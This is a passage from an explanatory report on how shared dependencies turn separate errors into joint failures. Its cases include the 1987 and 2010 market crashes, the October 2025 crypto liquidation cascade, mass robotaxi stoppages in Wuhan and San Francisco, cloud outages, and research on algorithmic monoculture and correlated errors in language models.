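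That method works for one fund, but if many funds use it, their sales push prices down and the formula requires all of them to sell again. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms found that bad trade figures and a tax proposal had started the decline, which then set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers. Other traders knew the insurers would have to sell more, so they sold first. On October 19, 1987, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. In the four trading days to October 19, the Dow fell 31 percent and US shares lost about $1 trillion, though only 3 percent of all shares changed hands.

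The insurers' formula reacted to price and the 2010 program reacted to volume, but both were built on the assumption that there would always be buyers. The task force called this an "illusion of liquidity". The market had enough liquidity for a few sellers but far too little when, in the task force's words, "everyone showed up on the same side of the market at once".

Human market-makers coped no better with the volume of selling in October 1987. They could not keep price changes smooth under such pressure, and some traded less because of rumors that a clearinghouse or a large investment bank might fail. Some NASDAQ dealers didn't answer their phones, which had the same effect on sellers as a trading program switching itself off. WatersTechnology's *Brady Panel Recommendations Leave Room For Interpretation* summarizes the task force's view that such difficulty in reaching the market helped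 drive the fall. The stock and futures markets also became disconnected, as they may have in 2010. After midday on October 19, the New York exchange's electronic order system was no longer useful to the traders who kept share and futures prices in line.

Kyle lists several similarities between high-frequency traders and the human market-makers they replaced. Both hold positions briefly, and both sell at the market price to get out of a bad one. The programs acted much faster. The 1987 crash took days and prices stayed low for a long time, while in 2010 prices recovered most of their losses within the hour. But there was more bad news in 1987, and shares may have been overpriced then, so the quick recovery in 2010 doesn't prove that programs handle a panic better.

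### Would a duty to quote have helped?

The flash crash revived the idea of making fast traders keep quoting, as the specialists had to. InvestmentNews' *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?* describes a proposal to require market-makers to offer the best available price at least 5 percent of the time and post further orders at staggered prices. Its supporters thought this would make trading more resilient, but they conceded that no market-maker rules could have prevented the May 6 crash. William O'Brien, who ran the exchange operator Direct Edge, objected that in a rout no trader will obey a rule that forces him out of business.

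The evidence from 1987 mostly supports O'Brien. Specialists had both the duty and privileges that made it worth accepting. On the first day, more of them traded against the market's direction than with it, but by the second day this was no longer true. A duty can get a market-maker to absorb ordinary swings, but it doesn't provide the money to absorb a sale many times larger than the market-maker's capital. The task force questioned whether specialists had enough capital.

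Firms already had a duty to quote in 2010, but they met it with placeholder quotes at prices no one would reasonably accept. A useful duty would need to limit how far quotes can be from the market price. Regulators later banned placeholder quotes and added circuit breakers for individual shares, which are rules that pause trading automatically.

### Many programs in 2010, one engine per exchange in 2025

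Unlike ambulance dispatch or surge pricing, the E-mini market had no single coordinator. More than 15,000 accounts traded there that week in May 2010, and their programs were connected only through the prices, volume and order book they all watched. The fund company could have stopped its own sale, but it could not have told anyone else to buy. The closest thing to a central control was the exchange's pause, which could only stop everyone from trading for a moment.

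Cryptocurrency exchanges work differently, as traders found out on October 10, 2025. Many of them held perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. A trader can deposit $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position, and a 10 percent fall would then use up the deposit. The exchange closes the position before that happens, without the trader's consent. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that centralized exchanges usually carry out these liquidations themselves. If the price is already falling, the exchange's sale pushes it down further, and the next trader's deposit may run out.

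That day President Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff on China. White writes that Bitcoin fell by more than $10,000 in minutes, and exchanges liquidated positions worth $19 billion. According to CoinGecko, they liquidated $3.21 billion of that in a single minute, at 21:15 UTC.

These totals may well be too low. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* reports that Binance, the largest exchange, publishes at most one liquidation per second for each contract, however many occur. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance has also withdrawn its detailed files of past liquidations, so researchers must infer forced sales from their effects.

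When forced sales do not raise enough to cover the losses, the exchange balances its books by closing the positions of traders who bet the right way, a practice called auto-deleveraging. On Hyperliquid, another large exchange, this happened to about $2.05 billion of positions, much of it within five minutes, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) puts the uncovered losses there at $304.5 million and the amount that Hyperliquid's rule took from winning traders at $704.6 million, more than twice what was needed. Some of those traders had bet on a fall only to protect coins they owned, and closing the bet left their coins unprotected.

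It is disputed whether exchanges' own faults made the crash worse, especially at Binance. Some coins meant to hold a steady value or follow another coin fell far below their intended value there. Traders had used them as deposits, so the engine calculated that those traders had run out of money. Seward & Kissel's *gone in 60 seconds*, a law firm's note, says that the prices used for such liquidations came from a single source, and that an index of several exchanges might have changed the outcome. That would make the price feed a common dependency, like the shared address file of the Los Angeles taxis.

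Binance admitted brief technical failures after 21:18 UTC in its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, but denied that the fall of those coins caused the crash. In a later review, reported by CryptoNewz (2026), the company blamed the tariff shock, heavy borrowing and thin order books, and said that about 75 percent of liquidations came before its price index went wrong. Binance has an interest in this version, but the timing gives it some support, since the worst minute CoinGecko reported came before the technical failures. The remaining quarter is still a lot of forced sales. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation within days and then promised another $300 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

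*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) compares seven such episodes, but records of individual trades were available to measure the forced sales directly only for October 2025. It describes the process as subcritical, meaning that each forced sale set off, on average, fewer than one more. This is the same condition under which selling settles in the E-mini example. A subcritical loop dies out by itself but can still multiply a shock. If each sale leads to 0.8 others, the total is five times the original.

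The 2010 flash crash remains better documented than any later event. In the 24 hours ending early on December 5, 2026, exchanges liquidated $3.74 billion as bitcoin fell 14 percent. This was the fifth-largest such event on record, according to EconoTimes' *Crypto Exchanges Liquidate $3.74 Billion in Fifth-Largest Event on Record* (2026).

To prevent a repeat, an exchange can change its own liquidation engine without anyone else's agreement, for instance by taking prices from several markets or selling large positions more slowly. In 2010, a safer selling program at one firm would have left thousands of other firms unchanged. But each crypto exchange controls only its own engine. On October 10, several exchanges were selling the same coins under similar rules, and one exchange's forced sales lowered the prices that the others used to decide whom to liquidate next.

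## Why can a whole fleet of driverless taxis stop at once?

The cars in a driverless taxi fleet all run one company's software and rely on its maps, network and staff, whereas the trading programs of 2010 belonged to thousands of different firms. On three evenings between December 2025 and July 2026, dozens or more of these cars got stuck in traffic, in one case at almost the same moment.

### What the car decides and what it gets from the operator

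A driverless taxi's onboard computer uses cameras and other sensors to work out what is around the car, then steers and brakes. The operator's dispatch system chooses the next passenger. The operator also provides maps of lanes, signals and closed roads, sends out new software, and calls cars in to charge.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, employs people who answer questions from its cars when the software is unsure what to do, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). For example, they may confirm that an intersection is safe to cross, and the car then drives across by itself.

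Driverless taxis that run the same software share its faults. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026, after some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Every car had these faults, but they showed only when a car encountered a closed lane or an officer's hand signals.

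Many cars can stop together only if something affects them all at about the same time. A system they all rely on, such as the network, may fail, too many cars may need help from the same few people, or all the cars may react the same way to the same road conditions.

### Wuhan, March 2026

The most sudden stoppage involved Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer quoted by Reuters (2026) put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. Some cars stopped on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

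Police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff went to the cars. Police said passengers got out safely and nobody was hurt, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). But Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions online videos in which other vehicles had rear-ended stopped cars.

Four weeks later, the cause had still not been published. The police spoke only of a "system failure". EVMagz reports that Apollo Go's customer service staff blamed "network abnormalities". The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that Baidu itself had not commented on the cause by April 29.

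The most likely explanation is that something all the cars depended on failed. They were on different roads but stopped at about the same time, and nobody reported a blackout or a crowd that could have affected them all. The cause could have been the network, a central server or a faulty software update. Preventing a repeat depends on knowing which one it was, because a second network connection would not protect the fleet from a bad update.

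If the cars did lose their connection, they may have stopped as a precaution. That is reasonable for a single car, which other drivers can usually get around, but it is a poor rule for 100 cars on a city's main roads, and the company's staff cannot reach them all at once.

### The San Francisco blackout, December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The best account of what happened to the robotaxis is Waymo's (2026) filing answering questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the company's two state regulators. Waymo at first treated its stoppage figures as confidential.

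Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes it first sends remote staff a request to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits for an answer. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution when it was starting out, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout.

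Some signals were out by noon, and Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers took longer. Some cars stood at intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo has not explained the timing, though the sun set at about 5 p.m. and Saturday evenings are busy. Waymo had been returning cars to the depot since about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended rides and sped up its efforts to park or recall cars. It resumed rides the next day except where the power was still out.

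Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, a category meant for cars that cannot proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Some of the stops were ordinary traffic delays unrelated to dark signals.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. It also reported that Waymo refused to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic.

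In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's agencies counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles. Another stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., so suspending rides did not quickly clear the roads.

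Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters was also backed up. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline, which suggests that the two services shared staff or systems.

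### How a queue for help stops cars that work

The blackout triggered the stoppage, but Waymo's account suggests that the cars stood still for so long mainly because they were waiting for help from too few remote workers. Waymo would not tell the supervisors how many cars it has for each remote worker, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose 800 cars share ten remote workers, who each answer two requests a minute. Together they can answer 20 a minute. If a car drives for *Z* minutes between requests and then stands still for *W* minutes until it gets an answer, it sends one request every *Z* + *W* minutes. Once all ten workers are constantly busy, the fleet's requests settle at the 20 a minute that they can answer:

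800 / (Z + W) = 20, which gives W = 40 − Z

| Minutes of driving between requests | Average minutes at a standstill | Cars at a standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.5 | About 3 |
| 30 | 10 | 200 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 10 | 30 | 600 |

On a normal day, each car asks for help every two hours, and the workers are busy a third of the time and answer immediately. If a blackout makes each car need help every 30 minutes, a quarter of the fleet is stopped at any moment, although no car or computer has broken down. The operator gets little warning because waits stay short until the workers are busy almost all the time.

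A team large enough for a small fleet can be too small after the fleet grows. If each car needs help once an hour, ten workers can serve 800 cars with almost no wait, but with 1,600 cars the average wait is 20 minutes. This fits Waymo's explanation that its checks had worked in smaller outages and that it was adapting them to its current scale.

A stalled car can also hold up the cars behind it. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, described lines of driverless cars where the first gets stuck and "the rest turn into paperweights", according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*. If those cars also send requests, the queue grows further, much as unanswered exception messages produced more messages in London's ambulance control room.

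Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. This shortens the queue because people check fewer decisions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the remote staff were catching real mistakes, which Waymo did not include in its filing.

### The Fourth of July, 2026

More than 100,000 people came to the northern edge of San Francisco on July 4, 2026, to see fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo robotaxis became stranded in the Presidio, a park beside the bridge (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). More than 30 of them blocked the show's only parking area for hours (KQED, *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown*). Some people were stuck behind the cars for over three hours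 (Small, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, 2026).

Waymo would not say how many of its cars had been in trouble. It blamed extreme congestion and said its roadside team had worked with the authorities to clear the cars. Many drove away once traffic eased, but others had run out of charge while idling and needed towing.

The cars seem to have stopped mainly because they reacted in the same way to the same conditions. No network or server is known to have failed. The cars met the same crowds and full streets, and those low on charge ran out in the same jam. A car with an empty battery still blocks the road after the traffic around it starts moving. A queue of requests to remote staff may also have contributed, since Waymo has not said whether its staff kept up that night.

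The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, thought the cars had contributed to the jam. In a letter to the state, he wrote that they had struggled even before the fireworks began and that by the end they were blocking key streets and "bringing traffic to a standstill". Before the show, Lurie had encouraged people to come by public transit, on foot, by bike or by ride-hailing.

An operator can prevent some of this by taking cars off the road early, which is much easier with one fleet than with thousands of independent drivers. Waymo reduced its Bay Area fleet ahead of heavy rain on November 18, 2026, and then paused service at around 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists only two cars stuck on San Francisco's streets. An operator could have prepared in the same way for the fireworks, which were planned, but not for the substation fire, which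 nobody could have forecast.

### Would human drivers have done better?

Human drivers also sat in gridlock for hours on July 4 around the nearby Marina district, according to Streetsblog SF's *Lack of Good Transit Is the Real Culprit* (2026), an opinion piece that blames poor public transit more than Waymo. One passenger told KQED that her bus had moved less than a block in 45 minutes. An official at the city's transportation agency said its system "simply could not handle the volume of people". In December, the dark signals would have jammed the streets even without robotaxis, and the city's agencies admit that they find it hard to separate the effects of the two. Both jams would still have happened without Waymo's cars, though they would probably have been smaller.

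People in a jam react in different ways. Some turn back, some park and walk, and some push into gaps. These choices don't always help. The bus passenger thought that "sneaky" drivers had made the traffic worse, and a car later sideswiped her bus. But at a dark signal, each human driver can decide when to go without waiting for the same small team to answer.

Human drivers also crash more. Waymo has found in its own analyses that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The result depends on which human drivers the company treats as comparable, but the difference is so large that only a serious error in the comparison could reverse it.

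A driverless fleet can have far fewer separate accidents than a human-driven one and still have more cars stop at the same time. Suppose each of 1,000 taxis with human drivers has a one in 1,000 chance of blocking a road on any given day, because of a crash or breakdown, independently of the others. The fleet will block a road about 365 times a year, with about five blockages on its worst day.

Suppose a driverless fleet of the same size has 80 percent fewer separate blockages, or about 73 a year, but once a year a shared fault stops 200 cars. It then has about 273 blockages a year, well below the human drivers' total, but 200 of them happen on one evening, when the city has enough tow trucks and police for perhaps a dozen.

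On the evidence so far, the crashes avoided probably matter more than the stoppages, because crashes injure and kill people and the known harm from these three evenings was mostly delay. But crash statistics would not include a patient harmed when a stalled car delayed an ambulance. San Francisco's agencies worry most about larger fleets in a larger emergency, such as an earthquake followed by fires, when stalled cars could block an evacuation route.

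### What regulators have asked for since

Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles after the Wuhan stoppage, and that Baidu had to suspend its service in the city during the investigation. Reuters could not immediately confirm either claim, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Some cities have since resumed issuing permits, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

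California had adopted new rules by May 2026. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The state can limit a fleet's size when public safety requires it, according to CDLLife. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the rules also set standards for training and licensing remote staff.

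The 30-second rule directly addresses the December hotline queue. The two-minute rule should help when cars are working and the streets are open, but a car that has lost its connection, run out of charge or been boxed in by traffic cannot leave.

San Francisco's agencies asked the state utilities commission to also require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with the city, and data on where stoppages happen and how long they last. In July, Lurie asked the state to make companies prove they can handle large crowds before they deploy their cars. Kevin Mullin, a member of Congress from the Bay Area, has proposed a federal law that would require response plans and a round-the-clock hotline, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed*. The bill would also require the US road safety agency to write national emergency standards.

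KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" after several encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. If a human taxi driver enters a closed lane, the state can suspend that driver's license. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so the order applied to the whole fleet.

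## How does dependence on one coordinator turn separate errors into joint failures?

Agents that depend on one coordinator tend to fail at the same time, as the robotaxis in Wuhan did, even if they don't fail more often than independent agents. Simultaneous failures make the worst day worse, and adding more agents does little to prevent this.

### The same average, a different worst day

Suppose 100 agents each fail on 5 percent of days. If they fail independently, an average of five fail per day. If they all follow one coordinator that gives bad instructions on 5 percent of days, the average is still five, but all 100 fail on one day in 20 and none fail on the other days.

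| | Independent agents | Agents that all follow one coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that nobody fails | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that 20 or more fail | About 1 in 10 million | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 0.05¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻¹³¹ | 5% |

The coordinated group looks better most of the time. Someone who watched it for ten days would have a 60 percent chance of seeing no failures.

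Joint failures can be better or worse than separate ones, depending on their consequences. If each failure costs $100 to repair, the two groups cost the same in the long run. The coordinated group is much worse if simultaneous failures overwhelm the people who deal with them, as with stalled robotaxis. Its agents also can't serve as backups for one another, because when one fails, the other 99 do too. But if each of the 100 agents writes one part of a program that needs every part to work, the coordinated group is far better, because it succeeds on 95 percent of days and the independent group almost never does.

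Most real systems fall in between. Suppose the coordinator makes all 100 agents fail on 1 percent of days, and on the other days each agent fails independently about 4 percent of the time. The average is still about five failures a day, and almost every day looks as it would if the agents were independent, but all 100 now fail together about once every 100 days.

### Why adding agents stops helping

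Some outcomes depend on the agents' average error, such as a company's average of many forecasts or a price moved by many traders' orders. In these cases, independent errors largely cancel out, but correlated errors do not.

Let each agent's error have variance σ², a measure of how widely it varies, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always move together. The variance of the sum of N errors is the N individual variances plus N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides its variance by N²:

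Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second stays the same. The table shows the variance of the average when σ² = 1.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.307 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.301 | 1 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the first ten agents provide most of the benefit. The next 990 reduce the variance only from 0.37 to about 0.30, a level that three or four independent agents could have achieved.

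The formula does not account for constant bias. If every agent's estimate is always 10 too high, the average is also 10 too high, however small the variance. The formula also does not give the chance that all the agents fail together. In the mixed example above, the correlation between two agents' failures is about 0.19. If the failure rate instead varied smoothly from day to day (following a beta distribution), with the average and correlation unchanged, all 100 agents would fail together on only about one day in 60 million.

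Correlation can also be useful when the agents are right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to AI agents trading in a simulated market. When the agents received an accurate signal of what the asset was worth, adding more of them kept the price closer to that value. When the researchers also gave every agent the same comments claiming that the signal was 25 to 30 percent too high, the pricing error grew with the number of AI agents. It reached five to seven times the baseline when they made up all the ordinary traders. The researchers ran each condition only three times, but the effect was large. How strongly the errors of real language models are correlated has to be measured separately.

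Shared dependence matters to insurers because they rely on most customers not making claims at the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of deployments depend on three providers of AI models, so a defect at one of them could lead to many claims at once. The lead author works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the subject.

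In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study the worst losses instead of the average. They find that a model shared by many agents creates a minimum level of severe loss that remains however many agents there are. They argue that only limiting the shared dependence beforehand, not monitoring, can lower this minimum. Their conclusion depends on assuming that no reviewer can intercept an irreversible action. Monitoring should help where someone can stop a payment before it goes out.

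### Four routes to correlated failure

Agents' failures can become correlated in four main ways, and none of them strictly requires a central coordinator.

| Route | Example | Is a central coordinator necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong input | False sell orders misled many firms' trading programs in 2010 | No, a shared source of data is enough |
| The same decision rule | Portfolio insurers all sold as prices fell in 1987 | No, separate firms can use the same formula |
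| A common dependency | Waymo's cars waited for the same remote staff during the San Francisco blackout | No, a shared network or power supply is enough, though a coordinator is also a common dependency |
| Congestion that the agents cause by acting alike | Drivers crowd onto the road that was faster ten minutes ago | No, similar choices and limited room are enough |

A central coordinator, however, can create all four routes to joint failure at once. Every agent receives its information, the coordinator applies one rule to all of them, they cannot work properly without it, and its instructions may send them to the same place at the same time. But it can also relieve congestion better than separate agents can, by spreading them out or holding some back.

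Each route needs a different remedy. Giving agents different rules, for instance, does not help if they all need the same server.

An outage in Google's London cloud region on October 20, 2026, combined all four. A cloud region consists of several zones, and regional services should keep working when one zone fails. According to Google Cloud's incident report (2026), a fault in an underground cable cut the power to a data center in one zone. Two controllers, one a standby, should then have started the diesel generators. Staff had disconnected a second power feed for repairs, but the sensors were on the live side of the open breaker and still detected voltage. Both controllers read the same sensors and ran the same logic, so neither started the generators.

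Staff tried to switch the power supply remotely, but the control system blocked them because of the same false reading. The batteries ran out about seven minutes after the power failed. Work then moved automatically to the neighboring zones and used up their spare capacity. Some regional services stalled because they depended on components in the zone that had lost power. Most customers had service again after about six hours.

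Like the backup computers in taxi dispatch, the standby controller could not protect against an error that both machines shared. A company that thinks it has spread its risk can have the same problem. On February 27, 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety filter that served all of Google's Gemini models. For about two hours, customers had elevated error rates with every available version, from 2.0 to 3.0. Assigning AI agents different Gemini versions would have added some variety to their answers, but would not have protected a company from this failure.

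### When a better shared algorithm leaves everyone worse off

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing breaks. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modeled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own staff or a shared algorithm, which is more accurate. The two staffs make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

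In a simplified example, one of three candidates is a star who would earn either firm $100,000, and the other two would add nothing. The algorithm ranks the star first 90 percent of the time and last the other 10 percent. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the star first 75 percent of the time and last the other 25 percent. The table shows a firm's expected earnings.

| | The other firm uses the algorithm | The other firm uses its recruiter |
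|---|---|---|
| This firm uses the algorithm | $45,000 | $56,250 |
| This firm uses its recruiter | $41,250 | $46,875 |

Each firm earns more with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both use it and expect to earn $45,000 each. Both would expect to earn more if they relied on their own recruiters, because the two recruiters both miss the star only 6.25 percent of the time, while the algorithm is wrong 10 percent of the time and makes both firms pass over the star.

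The firms would do better still if one used the algorithm and the other used its recruiter, since they would miss the star only 2.5 percent of the time. But the firm with the recruiter would then want to switch to the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, where a new road slows everyone down.

They proved that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. The first is that a fresh opinion is valuable, meaning that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each list is better on average than the second candidate on the same list. The other is that a firm choosing second does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking.

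These conditions hold in several standard models of ranking errors, but not all. In the Plackett-Luce model, sharing an algorithm does no harm. With another kind of error and 15 candidates, a firm can even do better by sharing its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. A large enough gain in accuracy also outweighs the loss of variety. In the example above, both firms would benefit from an algorithm that was right 95 percent of the time.

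The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are mostly small. In one with three candidates, two firms that shared the algorithm did about 4 percent worse than two that used their own staff. In another with three firms, the average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551.

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm makes its own best choice, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best possible, for any number of firms and sources of advice. (The 2021 author is Jon Kleinberg.) They conclude that monoculture is "not that bad". But half is a weak guarantee, and it requires that no candidate has a negative value and that rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The guarantee weakens when rankings are biased and disappears if the bias is strong enough.

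Total value also doesn't measure what happens to individual applicants. Applicants can apply elsewhere if one recruiter underrates them, but they may get the same result everywhere if employers share an algorithm that underrates them. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this "outcome homogenization".

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Agents that depend on the same service can also keep it from recovering. In a metastable failure, an overload continues after its trigger has ended (Bronson et al., 2021, *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*).

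Slides by Charapko (2024), one of Bronson's co-authors, illustrate this with a system that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. A brief surge pushes it over the limit, and the overload creates more load. In many real systems, this happens because programs resend failed requests. After the surge ends, the extra load keeps the system overloaded, although it could handle the original 750. It recovers only if normal demand falls below 500.

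These numbers would fit a system in which overload doubles the number of requests. At 750 requests a second, retries bring the total to 1,500, so the system stays overloaded. At 500, the total is 1,000, which it can just handle. A short surge could therefore leave a system running at 750 stuck in overload, just as a short rush can leave a ride-hailing fleet in a wild goose chase. An operator who looked only at spare capacity might think the system was safe, because 25 percent was free before the surge.

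Keeping demand below 500 would prevent this but would leave half the capacity idle. Charapko considers it acceptable to run a system in the vulnerable range if its operators understand how it behaves and protect its weak points.

The engineer Marc Brooker praised the paper but thought it overstated how new its basic idea was, because specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew about such problems (Brooker, 2021).

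In a survey presented by Huang (2022), researchers searched more than 600 public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, most of which lasted between four and ten hours. Engineers' errors, such as faulty updates, helped trigger about 45 percent of these failures, and surges in load helped trigger about 35 percent. Retries helped sustain more than half. Companies do not publish reports of every outage, and many reports give few details, so the survey cannot show how common such failures are.

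A retry usually does no harm and often succeeds, since most faults are brief. It becomes harmful when thousands of programs retry against a service that is already at capacity.

### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

On June 12, 2025, an outage disrupted dozens of Google Cloud products, along with Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Meet. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), on the status page of the travel software company Ventrata, reproduces Google's full incident report.

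The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each incoming request has permission and is within its quota. Two weeks earlier, Google had added new code to it one region at a time, which should have limited the damage from any mistake. But the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the system. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. The careful rollout of the code did not prevent this, because the data that triggered the fault reached every region at once.

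Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions began to recover, but in some larger ones, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded a database table by all trying to read it at once. Google called this a "herd effect". Service Control lacked a standard safeguard that makes each copy wait a random and increasing time before it tries again.

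Full recovery in the Iowa region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Engineers had to limit how many copies could start at once and send some traffic to other databases.

This fits the pattern of a metastable failure, because the overload continued after engineers had switched off the faulty code. The report does not use that term or show whether the table would have recovered without help. Smaller regions used the same program but had no comparable overload, which suggests that the overload depended on how many copies restarted together.

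The outage also took down the system that Google uses to tell customers about outages, so the first public notice came about an hour late. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. Agents may have the same problem if they can learn of a coordinator's failure only through that coordinator.

### Automation that could not repair itself

An outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, on October 20, 2025, began with software that maintained internet address records for a widely used database service. The service has hundreds of thousands of these records, too many for people to keep up to date by hand. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), three copies of the program worked independently so that one could fail without harm. One copy checked that its set of addresses was newer than the set in use, but it ran unusually late, and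 by the time it made the change, it replaced a newer set with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old set as part of a routine cleanup, which left the database with no address.

None of the three copies could repair the record, so operators fixed it by hand. They restored all the address information in a little over two and a half hours.

By then, a different AWS program had lost track of many of the physical servers it managed. It tried to register them all again, but there were so many that registrations expired before it finished, which added more work to the queue. AWS called this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. As Bainbridge had warned, the automation left people with the rare and difficult part of the job. Engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted parts of the program.

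AI services can get into similar loops. During an outage on June 10, 2026, about half of the prompts to Google's Gemini app failed. Google's *Incident affecting Gemini* (2026) explains that a rise in requests had overloaded a database that was already close to its limit. The service normally kept recent database answers in memory for one minute to avoid repeating queries. When the database began to fail, fewer answers reached the memory, so the service sent more than ten times as many queries.

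Engineers limited the queries, spread them more evenly across the database and extended the storage time from one minute to 20. The longer storage time makes another overload less likely, but it also means the service may use information up to 20 minutes old.

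## Do AI agents built on similar models make the same mistakes?

AI agents can make the same mistakes even when they run on separate servers under separate control. If two rival companies use language models trained on much the same text, their agents may misread the same contract clause or accept the same false rumor, even though the companies have no contact. On tests, language models give the same wrong answers far more often than they would by guessing at random. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from similarity between the models, and there is still little evidence from agents in everyday use.

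### Wrong answers in common

Two students who miss the same multiple-choice questions may choose different wrong answers. If their wrong answers keep matching, they may have learned from the same bad textbook. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in more than 350 language models, mostly using answers from two public rankings.

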